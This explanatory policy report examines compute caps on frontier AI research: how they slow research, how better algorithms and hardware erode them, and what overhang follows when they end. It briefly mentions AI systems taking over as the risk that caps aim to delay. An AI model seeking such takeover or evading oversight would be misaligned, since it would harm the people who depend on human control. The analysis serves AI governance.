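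Better models can also increase research labour without more chips. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

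If all of a company's labour sped up by that much, research under the absolute cap would run at 0.71 of its original speed instead of 0.51. But the pilot covered only one task, and its speed-up is measured in human hours. The chips that the agents used would also count towards a cap, so a model that saves human time by running for much longer would speed up research less under a cap.

### Can labour replace experiments?

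Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate extent. If labour can replace more compute than that, a capped developer can use clever agents to get by with fewer experiments. If it can replace less, extra agents mostly wait for experiment results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ equals 1. Keeping the same weights, the general version is:

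research speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table applies this version to the 15% cap before the fleet grows. It also shows what happens if labour becomes ten times as productive without using more of the capped compute.

| σ | Capped speed, labour unchanged | Capped speed, labour × 10 | Uncapped speed, labour × 10 | Reduction from the cap, labour × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
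| 0.5 (complements) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 75% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.51 | 1.82 | 3.55 | 49% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.58 | 3.82 | 4.79 | 20% |

If labour is unchanged, σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, has a fairly small effect on how much the cap slows research. Once labour is abundant, whether the cap works depends on σ. If labour and compute are complements, the capped developer can't get much beyond half its original speed, no matter how good its agents are. If they are substitutes, it can do research almost four times as fast as before the cap.

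Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their baseline estimate, labour and compute were substitutes. In a second estimate, which accounted for tests on frontier models needing more compute as those models grow, the two were complements. Data from four companies can't show which estimate is right, particularly since labour has never been nearly unlimited.

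The two results differ partly because nobody knows how far experiments on small models can stand in for experiments on large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example where they could not. Multi-query attention, a 2019 technique, reduces how much memory part of a model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was little problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. A developer that could run only small experiments might have missed its value.

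Davidson considered the need for compute-heavy experiments the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration, but not a decisive one. Abundant AI labour could find subtle bugs before an experiment runs, stop experiments once the result is clear, and study the results more carefully. Researchers can also develop many improvements, such as better prompts and tools, without large experiments. In Davidson's work, a single such improvement often helped more in a particular domain than a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase.

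Many economists Davidson spoke to expected bottlenecks to matter more. In the most extreme version of their view, no amount of cognitive labour could make progress more than two or three times as fast. That is close to the case where σ is 0.5, in which unlimited labour with uncapped compute raises speed to at most 2.2.

The evidence from Anthropic leans towards labour and compute being complements. One employee told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another reported being limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. These researchers used cheaper labour to run more experiments rather than to get by with fewer. But Anthropic could keep adding compute, whereas a capped company would have a much stronger reason to economise on it.

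For the same reason, METR's outlook for the coming year offers little help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Tadepalli agrees that compute for experiments is not an obvious bottleneck, but attributes this to Anthropic's freedom to scale it up, which a cap would take away.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so widely that the field should test the question directly. A useful test would be for one company to cap its research compute at half the usual level for several months while keeping its staff and models the same. Its rate of progress during that time would be better evidence of the effect of caps than another estimate from past data.

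### How long a delay?

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% share cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI improve faster and faster. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

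Their estimate is close to the 13 months in the worked example, but the agreement is weak evidence because the example holds labour fixed. It therefore leaves out the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion, in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

The AI Futures Project modelled its stricter August proposal with its own forecasting model, which does include AI's growing contribution to research. The effective share of compute for capabilities was 10%, counting the leakage the project expects from published safety work.

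In the worked example, a 10% share would reduce research speed to 0.43 and limit the total delay to about 16 months. The AI Futures Project's policy would take effect later than Dean and Larsen's, once AI could fully automate software engineering. The group ran the model with two sets of parameters, reflecting the median views of its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The results therefore depend on how fast they think AI would improve without a cap.

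The AI Futures Project also found that a constant share would add most of its delay while AI systems were still relatively weak. Suppose the first stage of an intelligence explosion would take twelve months at full speed and the last would take one. A cap that halved research speed throughout would add twelve months to the first stage but only one to the last. Fleet growth widens this gap under a share cap, because the developer has more research compute by the time it reaches the last stage.

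The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the delay to come later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. But it sees one advantage in slowing the early stages. If companies can't stop rivals from stealing their models or training on their outputs, keeping the leaders' models less capable for longer leaves rivals with less to copy.

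## How do better chips and algorithms erode a fixed cap?

A fixed cap weakens over time because developers learn to get more from the same hardware and the same amount of computation. Researchers describe part of this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. A cap in FLOP limits only physical compute, so a developer capped at 10^26 FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as those of 2025 can reach an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP by 2025 standards.

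### How long a fixed cap holds

Suppose a cap divides a developer's compute by k, and better methods multiply the value of each remaining unit by g every year. After t years, the developer's effective compute is g^t / k of what it was before the cap. It is back to its starting level when g^t equals k, which gives:

t = ln k / ln g

In the earlier example, a cap reduced research from 66% of the developer's starting fleet to 15%, so k is 4.4. If algorithms improve threefold a year, t is 1.48 / 1.10 years, or about 16 months. Halving the cap again would add only eight months, because at that rate algorithms double the value of compute every eight months.

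After 16 months, the developer can do what it could do before the cap, but it is still behind where it would have been without the cap, when it would have had the same better algorithms and at least 4.4 times the compute. Erosion is therefore most damaging to a cap meant to keep capabilities below some dangerous level. A cap meant only to slow a developer down can keep doing so long after the formula implies that its effect has gone.

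### What wears down each unit

Better algorithms erode every cap on compute. Whether better hardware does too depends on the unit.

| Unit of the cap | Faster chips | More computation per watt | Lower prices for computation | Running chips closer to full speed | Lower-precision arithmetic | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, or GPU-hours | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
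| H100-equivalents or FLOP/s | No | No | No | Yes | If the rating uses a higher precision | Yes |
| Megawatts | Only if they do more per watt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dollars | Only if they do more per dollar | Slightly, through electricity bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLOP performed | No | No | No | No | If low-precision operations count for less | Yes |

A share cap is missing from the table because it is not a fixed quantity. It also loosens as the developer's fleet grows.

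The two Nvidia fleets compared earlier give a rough idea of how fast better hardware erodes a cap on chips, power or spending. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 two years later. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a factor of 1.6 a year. In a GB200 system, it does about 1.8 times as much per watt and per dollar, or a factor of 1.3 a year. The GB300 came a year after that and offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, again a factor of about 1.3 a year. These figures cover one manufacturer over a few years, but they suggest that a cap on the number of chips erodes noticeably faster than a cap on power or spending.

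The whole industry's computing power is growing much faster than these rates, and the two are easy to confuse. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from selling more chips, which a holding cap would prevent.

As the table shows, better hardware doesn't increase the arithmetic a developer can do under a FLOP/s cap, but it can increase the number of agents the developer can run. The world's capacity for agent work grows 4.6-fold a year and its rated speed grows 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of rated speed grows about 1.8-fold. A developer whose fleet changed in the same way could run about 1.8 times as many agents each year without exceeding the cap. For AI-driven research, new hardware might therefore weaken a FLOP/s cap about as quickly as it appears to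 weaken a cap on the number of chips.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The value of g depends mostly on algorithms, and estimates of how fast they improve differ widely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how companies probably make these estimates. A company trains a new model, then uses its records of how older methods improved with compute to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to match it. In Davidson's invented example, the new model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the previous year's methods would have needed 10^26, so the gain is the ratio of the two, about 3.3.

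Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculated them this way. No company has published data that would confirm such a figure.

Researchers outside the companies, working from published models, have produced lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together with other innovations from the literature, these accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

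Another approach starts from algorithms' share of overall progress, which *My picture of the present in AI* puts at perhaps 60% or 80%. If training compute doubles every year and accounts for the rest of the progress, a 60% share implies that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, while an 80% share implies a factor of 16. Because a modest change in the share changes g so much, estimates of this kind can't show how long a cap would last.

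Algorithmic progress may have sped up in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of that, and OpenAI's progress on capability tests did not accelerate as much. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

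Pretraining loss also does not capture improvements in later training. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of capabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models equally good at predicting text, capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on pretraining alone would therefore leave a large source of progress uncapped, though some of that progress takes additional compute that a broader cap would count.

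The next table shows how long better chips and algorithms would take to undo the 77% cut in the earlier example. It uses the hardware rates above and three rates for algorithms: the 1.5 that small experiments suggest, a middle value of 3, and the rumoured 10.

| Unit of the cap | Hardware gains only | Algorithms × 1.5 a year | Algorithms × 3 a year | Algorithms × 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
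| Number of chips | 38 months | 20 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| Megawatts or dollars | 62 months | 26 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| FLOP performed | Never | 44 months | 16 months | 8 months |

If algorithms improve slowly, a cap set in FLOP lasts more than twice as long as a cap on chips. If they improve tenfold a year, a cap in any unit fails within eight months, so the choice of unit hardly matters. These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate under the cap, which is probably wrong for a cap on research.

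### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used at most 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. Radar Digital attributes the statement to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer that also gave the company's pretraining loss. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, instead attributes it to a post the same day by Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who thought outsiders had generally overestimated the compute needed to train Claude.

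The statement covers most of the year's models, including some that advanced the frontier. It includes the training of each released model but not the experiments that led to it. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

The largest models may well be exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the wording doesn't rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more, and he considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An estimate on the page of *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, assuming 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed. Anthropic has not published a figure for either model.

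Even with those exceptions, the disclosure shows that a per-run limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A regulator relying on outside estimates could also easily have set the limit too high. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a regulator's estimate is three times too high and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap is already a year out of date when it takes effect.

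The disclosure doesn't show how fast algorithms are improving. Anthropic credits them with much of the recent progress, but 自由時報 notes that the company did not publish which new methods it used or how much each one helped. To estimate the rate of improvement, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into an older model with the same capabilities.

California's SB 53 has the same problem, since its threshold is also 10^26 operations. Capable models trained with less compute could escape duties that lawmakers wrote for frontier models. Anthropic had already proposed in June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations.

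Stricter limits would last longer, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Anthropic's figure. A developer could train the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP model under that limit in a little over four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or in two years if they improved tenfold a year.

backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such plan, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since then are three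 times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

### More developers can reach the same limit

A limit in FLOP stays the same when chips become cheaper, but more people can afford to reach it. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed takes about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $174 million. If prices for the same computation fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cost drops to roughly $80 million after three years and $47 million after five.

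Better algorithms separately reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, matching the capability that 10^26 FLOP produces today would cost about $3 million in three years. A company that could not have afforded the original training run could then match its results while staying far below the limit.

Cheaper hardware increases the number of developers a regulator has to watch, even if the cap still prevents dangerous models. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models without exceeding the cap. felipecalerof argues that enforcement could eventually become infeasible, because rival countries and small groups would be able to exceed the cap whatever the leading companies did.

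The number of developers involved is hard to forecast. Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2030, based on spending on the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest. It warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projection.

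Cheaper hardware has already overtaken one set of American limits. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It treated machines above 195 MTOPS as supercomputers until 1994, when it raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996, exporters could sell faster machines without a licence to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, though the limits were lower for military buyers. The government then had to raise those limits five times in less than three years.

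| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers, MTOPS | Limit for military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year, and the military limit rose 95-fold. Ordinary products had caught up with the machines the rules treated as sensitive. In 1999, Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough for the government to classify as a weapon.

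Raising the limits didn't stop buyers from linking many permitted computers into a cluster faster than any single machine they were allowed to buy. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective because it rated each machine separately. The office also criticised the government for not properly justifying the increases.

AI developers could use the same trick. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

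Export controls are only partly comparable to a FLOP limit on AI. They restricted who could buy a machine, and the government could raise the limit once such machines were widespread. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a FLOP limit, because less computation is now enough to be dangerous, but cheaper hardware makes even the existing limit harder to enforce.

### Getting more from each experiment

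Researchers can also erode a cap on research compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by giving AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model or expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the result. A separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100.

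Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computation on the H100 or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human score on each problem as the standard. If a model matched that score with half the computation, its multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier compares Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each problem, not with one expert who was best at all of them. The multiplier of frontier models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

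If those gains carried over to a company's research, 2.1 doublings would undo the 77% cut. That would take about six months at the recent pace and about 30 months at the earlier one. A company that already uses Opus 5.5 would have the model's 2.3-fold advantage before the cap began, so only further improvements would erode the cap.

There are several reasons to expect less erosion than this in practice. The problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The multiplier also measures time saved on one chip. Halving the time a task takes is not equivalent to halving the hardware it needs, because a researcher who runs experiments one after another can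 learn from each.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. When speed is ignored, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, though none of the experts' submissions was classed as an invention either. Models had become much better at searching through known ideas and combining them.

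The benchmark's 40-hour budget also excluded the compute used to run the models themselves. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, the H100 accounted for at most $100 of that. The rest went to running the models, including the coding agent, and that compute would count towards a cap on all research compute.

More thinking seemed to help an older model, Opus 5.0. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep working between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. On these figures, a company short of chips for experiments could get some benefit from extra thinking, but it would not be a cheap substitute.

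### A cap slows the discovery of better methods

The erosion formula treats g as fixed, but a cap on research compute should lower g because researchers can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a rough idea of how much this helps. With labour unchanged, dividing research compute by k slows algorithmic progress to k^−0.45 of its earlier speed. For a limit in FLOP, the time to undo the cut becomes:

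t = k^0.45 × ln k / ln g

If k is 4.4, the cap lasts almost twice as long. The effect is much larger for deeper cuts, because they leave more to recover and also slow the recovery. The table below assumes that algorithms would improve threefold a year without the cap. Its last column assumes that half of this progress comes from research outside the cap, which continues at full speed and the developer can copy.

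| Cut in research compute | Progress unaffected by the cap | All progress slows | Half of progress comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 77% | 16 months | 32 months | 21 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 71 months | 37 months |

Outside research removes much of a cap's protection, especially if the cap is strict. Nobody knows what share of useful methods comes from outside any one company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves customers or runs products unrelated to frontier research, so the estimate doesn't imply that 85% of algorithmic progress happens elsewhere. But a cap on a single company would still leave others a great deal of hardware to use in looking for better methods.

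A cap on all the leading developers would do more, because none could rely on the others to continue at full speed. Even then, universities and uncapped companies would keep publishing methods, and a publication rule like the AI Futures Project's would spread some discoveries among the capped companies too.

The table also assumes that labour stays fixed, although more productive AI agents might make up for some of the missing experiments. The number of experiments that models needed in *TasteVal* was falling fast enough that it could cancel the benefit of a moderate cap within a year, if the models' skill transfers to larger-scale research. However, a capped company would probably take longer to produce the next generation of those models.

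Some improvements, like multi-query attention, help mainly in large models or training runs, which further protects a cap. Davidson gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer confined to small runs would gain little from it.

Davidson doubts that this makes much difference over a few months. In the example of how companies measure progress, training compute tripled between the two models, and the new methods appeared 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had kept training compute at the 2025 level, the gain would have been 2.5 times, so the growth in compute inflated the measured gain, but not by much. Davidson made up these numbers too, and would like companies to publish the real ones.

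Davidson's argument is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, though the two look very different. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 100-fold in small models and 22,000-fold overall, but their estimate covers 11 years in which training runs grew enormously. Davidson is considering what happens between one model and the next.

How much this helps a cap therefore depends on how far the cap reduces the scale at which developers work. A 77% cut makes the largest run 4.4 times smaller if the developer divides its compute as before, and most methods that work at the original size should still work. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would force a developer used to runs of 10^26 to work at a hundredth of that scale, where many recent methods might lose much of their advantage. Slower research and the loss of scale both make strict caps last longer than the simple formula implies, but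 neither makes mild caps last much longer.

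## Should a cap change over time, and what happens when it ends?

Better algorithms let a capped developer do more each year with the same compute, so a government that wants to hold capabilities down has to keep lowering the cap. But each reduction widens the overhang, which is the gap between what the developer is allowed to do and what it could quickly do with the hardware available if the limit ended or someone broke it. A government worried about overhang would instead let the cap rise.

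A rough calculation shows how far the two aims conflict. Suppose a cap starts at a developer's current compute, which would otherwise grow fourfold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year whichever rule applies. The table shows the results after two years, in multiples of the starting level.

| Rule | Compute allowed | Effective compute | Possible jump in compute if the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
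| Cap falls to a third each year | 0.11 | 1 | 144-fold |
| Cap stays fixed | 1 | 9 | 16-fold |
| Cap doubles each year | 4 | 36 | 4-fold |
| No cap | 16 | 144 | None |

The falling cap holds effective compute steady, but allows a 144-fold jump when the cap ends. Under the doubling cap, effective compute rises 36-fold while the cap is in place and can then jump only fourfold. The calculation assumes that the industry keeps building hardware as fast as before and that the cap doesn't slow the discovery of better algorithms. Both assumptions are doubtful, and both make the jump look larger than it would probably be.

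### Why a short pause may gain little

felipecalerof judges a slowdown by how much time it adds in a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which preparation does the most good. The window comes shortly before AI systems become dangerous. Models in it are similar enough to dangerous ones for safety experiments to be informative, and capable enough to help with the research.

Suppose the window would normally begin six months from now and last twelve months. A six-month pause on large training runs, followed by progress at the old speed, would delay the window by six months but leave it twelve months long. If progress instead ran at double speed for the six months after the pause, the window would last only nine months, from month 9 to month 18. felipecalerof expects developers to catch up only partly, which would shorten the window by less. A cap that halved the speed of progress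 from the start and stayed in force would lengthen the window to 24 months.

Progress could speed up after a pause, which felipecalerof calls a snapback, because chips and algorithms keep improving while large runs are on hold. When the pause ends, the same money pays for a larger run, and better algorithms get more out of it. The higher expected return then attracts more investment.

Modelling by the AI Futures Project also suggests that brief delays to training do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would postpone them by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

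felipecalerof therefore prefers a cap that rises slowly, starting before the window and lasting throughout it. Nobody knows exactly where the window is, and a pause that comes too early stops people from learning more about that. A rising cap also releases some of the overhang as it goes. This matters even if the government never intends to lift the cap, because a larger overhang gives companies and countries more to gain from breaking it.

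A pause could still be the better choice if harm jumps suddenly at some level of capability, or if there are no reliable signs that the level is near. felipecalerof also accepts that a government might slow progress on the way into the window, pause it for a while, then let it continue slowly. More time in the window also gives thieves longer to steal models and lets more developers reach the same capabilities, so it helps only if people use it to prepare.

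### Will developers catch up?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that an overhang leads to rapid progress only if the cap either ends suddenly or fails to stop evasion, and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. If a cap is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter, however large it becomes.

A cap can end suddenly, for example if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts suggests planning from the start for what will replace the cap, and perhaps raising the cap gradually instead of letting it expire.

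Whether developers could catch up is harder to predict. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, a developer could catch up just by buying more compute. But developers also learn from each increase in scale. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better for a team that had done one of 10^27 the year before. A slowed company would also have less of the revenue, investment, staff and data that more capable models bring in. AI Impacts concludes that the outcome would be somewhere between full catch-up and resuming at the old speed, but doesn't know where.

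A usage cap lets a company sell the compute it can't use for research, so the company would lose less revenue than under a holding cap and have more money to spend on catching up when the cap ended.

The overhang in algorithms depends on whether researchers can keep experimenting. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments that use compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If the model is right, a cap on all research compute would leave few unused methods available when it ends, because researchers could not run the experiments needed to find them. A per-run cap would leave many more, since small experiments could continue. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable and that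 this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

A long cap might also slow hardware progress. felipecalerof suggests that a cap lasting, for example, five years would reduce demand for chips, and that chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production. The overhang would then grow more slowly the longer the cap lasted. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect. felipecalerof is not confident about its size, which depends on how demand responds and how much the largest buyers have already committed to spend.

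The effect should also be stronger under a holding cap, which directly limits how many chips developers can buy. A share cap might barely reduce demand for chips if customers want the compute freed from research. The AI industry is already short of compute, so they probably will want it.

### When each cap ends

The effects of ending a cap would depend on which kind it was. In the earlier worked example, the developer's fleet quadruples each year unless the rule freezes it, and research normally uses 66% of the fleet. The table shows what happens in that example if each rule ends after two years and the developer returns research to its 66% share. Research compute and speed are multiples of their starting levels.

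| Rule | Research compute before the end | Research compute just after | Research speed before the end | Research speed just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% share cap | 3.6 | 16 | 1.79 | 3.48 |
| Absolute cap | 0.23 | 16 | 0.51 | 3.48 |
| Frozen fleet, divided as before | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When either usage cap ends, the developer can move chips from customers back to research. Its research speed almost doubles when the share cap ends and rises nearly sevenfold when the absolute cap ends. Dean and Larsen's example company could move its chips back much faster than anyone could build a data centre.

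Some of the chips would be hard to switch from serving customers to other work. Customers have contracts, and chips arranged to serve them may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. But running AI agents and generating training data are technically much the same as serving customers, so a fleet built for customers would be useful for AI-driven research almost immediately.

Ending the freeze has no immediate effect in the table because the developer must first get more hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the time from starting a project to deploying the result will lengthen as projects require more compute. A developer trying to make up for two lost years of growth would be planning an unusually large expansion.

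The developer could shorten the wait in two ways. If the cap applied only to certain companies, others would have kept buying chips, and the developer could rent theirs. Only a limit on total chip supply would prevent this. The developer could also reserve power and build empty data centers while the cap was in force, unless the cap covered those too. It would have strong reasons to prepare like this, particularly if it knew when the cap would end.

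A usage cap can be lifted quickly, which is useful to a government that fears falling behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would take about a year to catch up, and argues that the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, attributes the American advantage mainly to having about nine times as much AI compute as China. A usage cap would preserve that advantage. But if the United States froze its hardware while China's doubled every year, the advantage would be gone in a little over three years.

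Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume from a worse position. On Parrack's figures, a holding cap that applied only in the United States would carry more of that risk than a usage cap. A usage cap, though, leaves developers with idle capacity. That capacity lets a government respond quickly to a rival, but it also lets a developer race ahead if the cap fails.

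### Unused compute under an international agreement

The AI Futures Project is more worried about unused compute under international agreements than under domestic rules. It expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so if China doesn't slow down too, whereas an international agreement could last for years or even decades. Over that time, countries could accumulate a lot of compute that they weren't using to improve AI. The group calls this compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed.

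Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this to the group's own plan for a US-China agreement. If the deal broke down, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. For someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99%, a faster race adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the stockpiled compute could make things much worse.

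The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute, but only by accepting the destruction of their own. In the group's *AI 2040* scenario, this would cover compute built after the deal, and one method is to give each country kill switches for the other's chips. A country that left the agreement could then not expect to keep the hardware it had built while the deal was in force.

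If it worked, the arrangement would let countries use a growing fleet for ordinary purposes, as under a usage cap, but leave them with little more hardware at the end of the deal than they had at the start. The overhang in algorithms would remain, because the plan would make AI research public and both countries would still know the better methods after the chips were gone. The plan also depends on each government believing that the other would give up its compute. A false alarm could destroy hardware that hospitals and businesses relied on.

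*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor compute and threaten each other's chips, but includes very little about how they would make decisions. Two countries that could destroy each other's chips would still need a way to agree on next year's limit.

### Schedules and automatic triggers

The simplest way to revise a cap is to write the changes into the law in advance. felipecalerof suggests forecasting how fast AI will progress and setting a schedule for the limit that would apply unless someone overrode it. The legislature or an agency would make most of the decisions before any crisis, and companies could plan around them.

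A schedule relies on forecasts of AI progress, which have been poor. Greenblatt's forecasts for this year, for example, were well below the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so a schedule based on them would probably have been too loose by autumn. An agency could override the schedule, but if it had to do so often, the schedule would provide little certainty.

A government could instead change the cap when specified events occur. felipecalerof suggests these automatic circuit-breakers because AI moves fast and central authorities decide slowly. For an intelligence explosion, the triggers might combine how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of compute goes to internal research, and how fast test scores are rising. Anthropic's September disclosure included two similar measures, the share of research that AI leads and how compute is divided, and a third measure of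 how well the company oversees its AI agents.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to write a trigger that works automatically. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires the company to see, or expect to see, capabilities advance at twice the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also plausibly come from automation rather than from more compute or other inputs.

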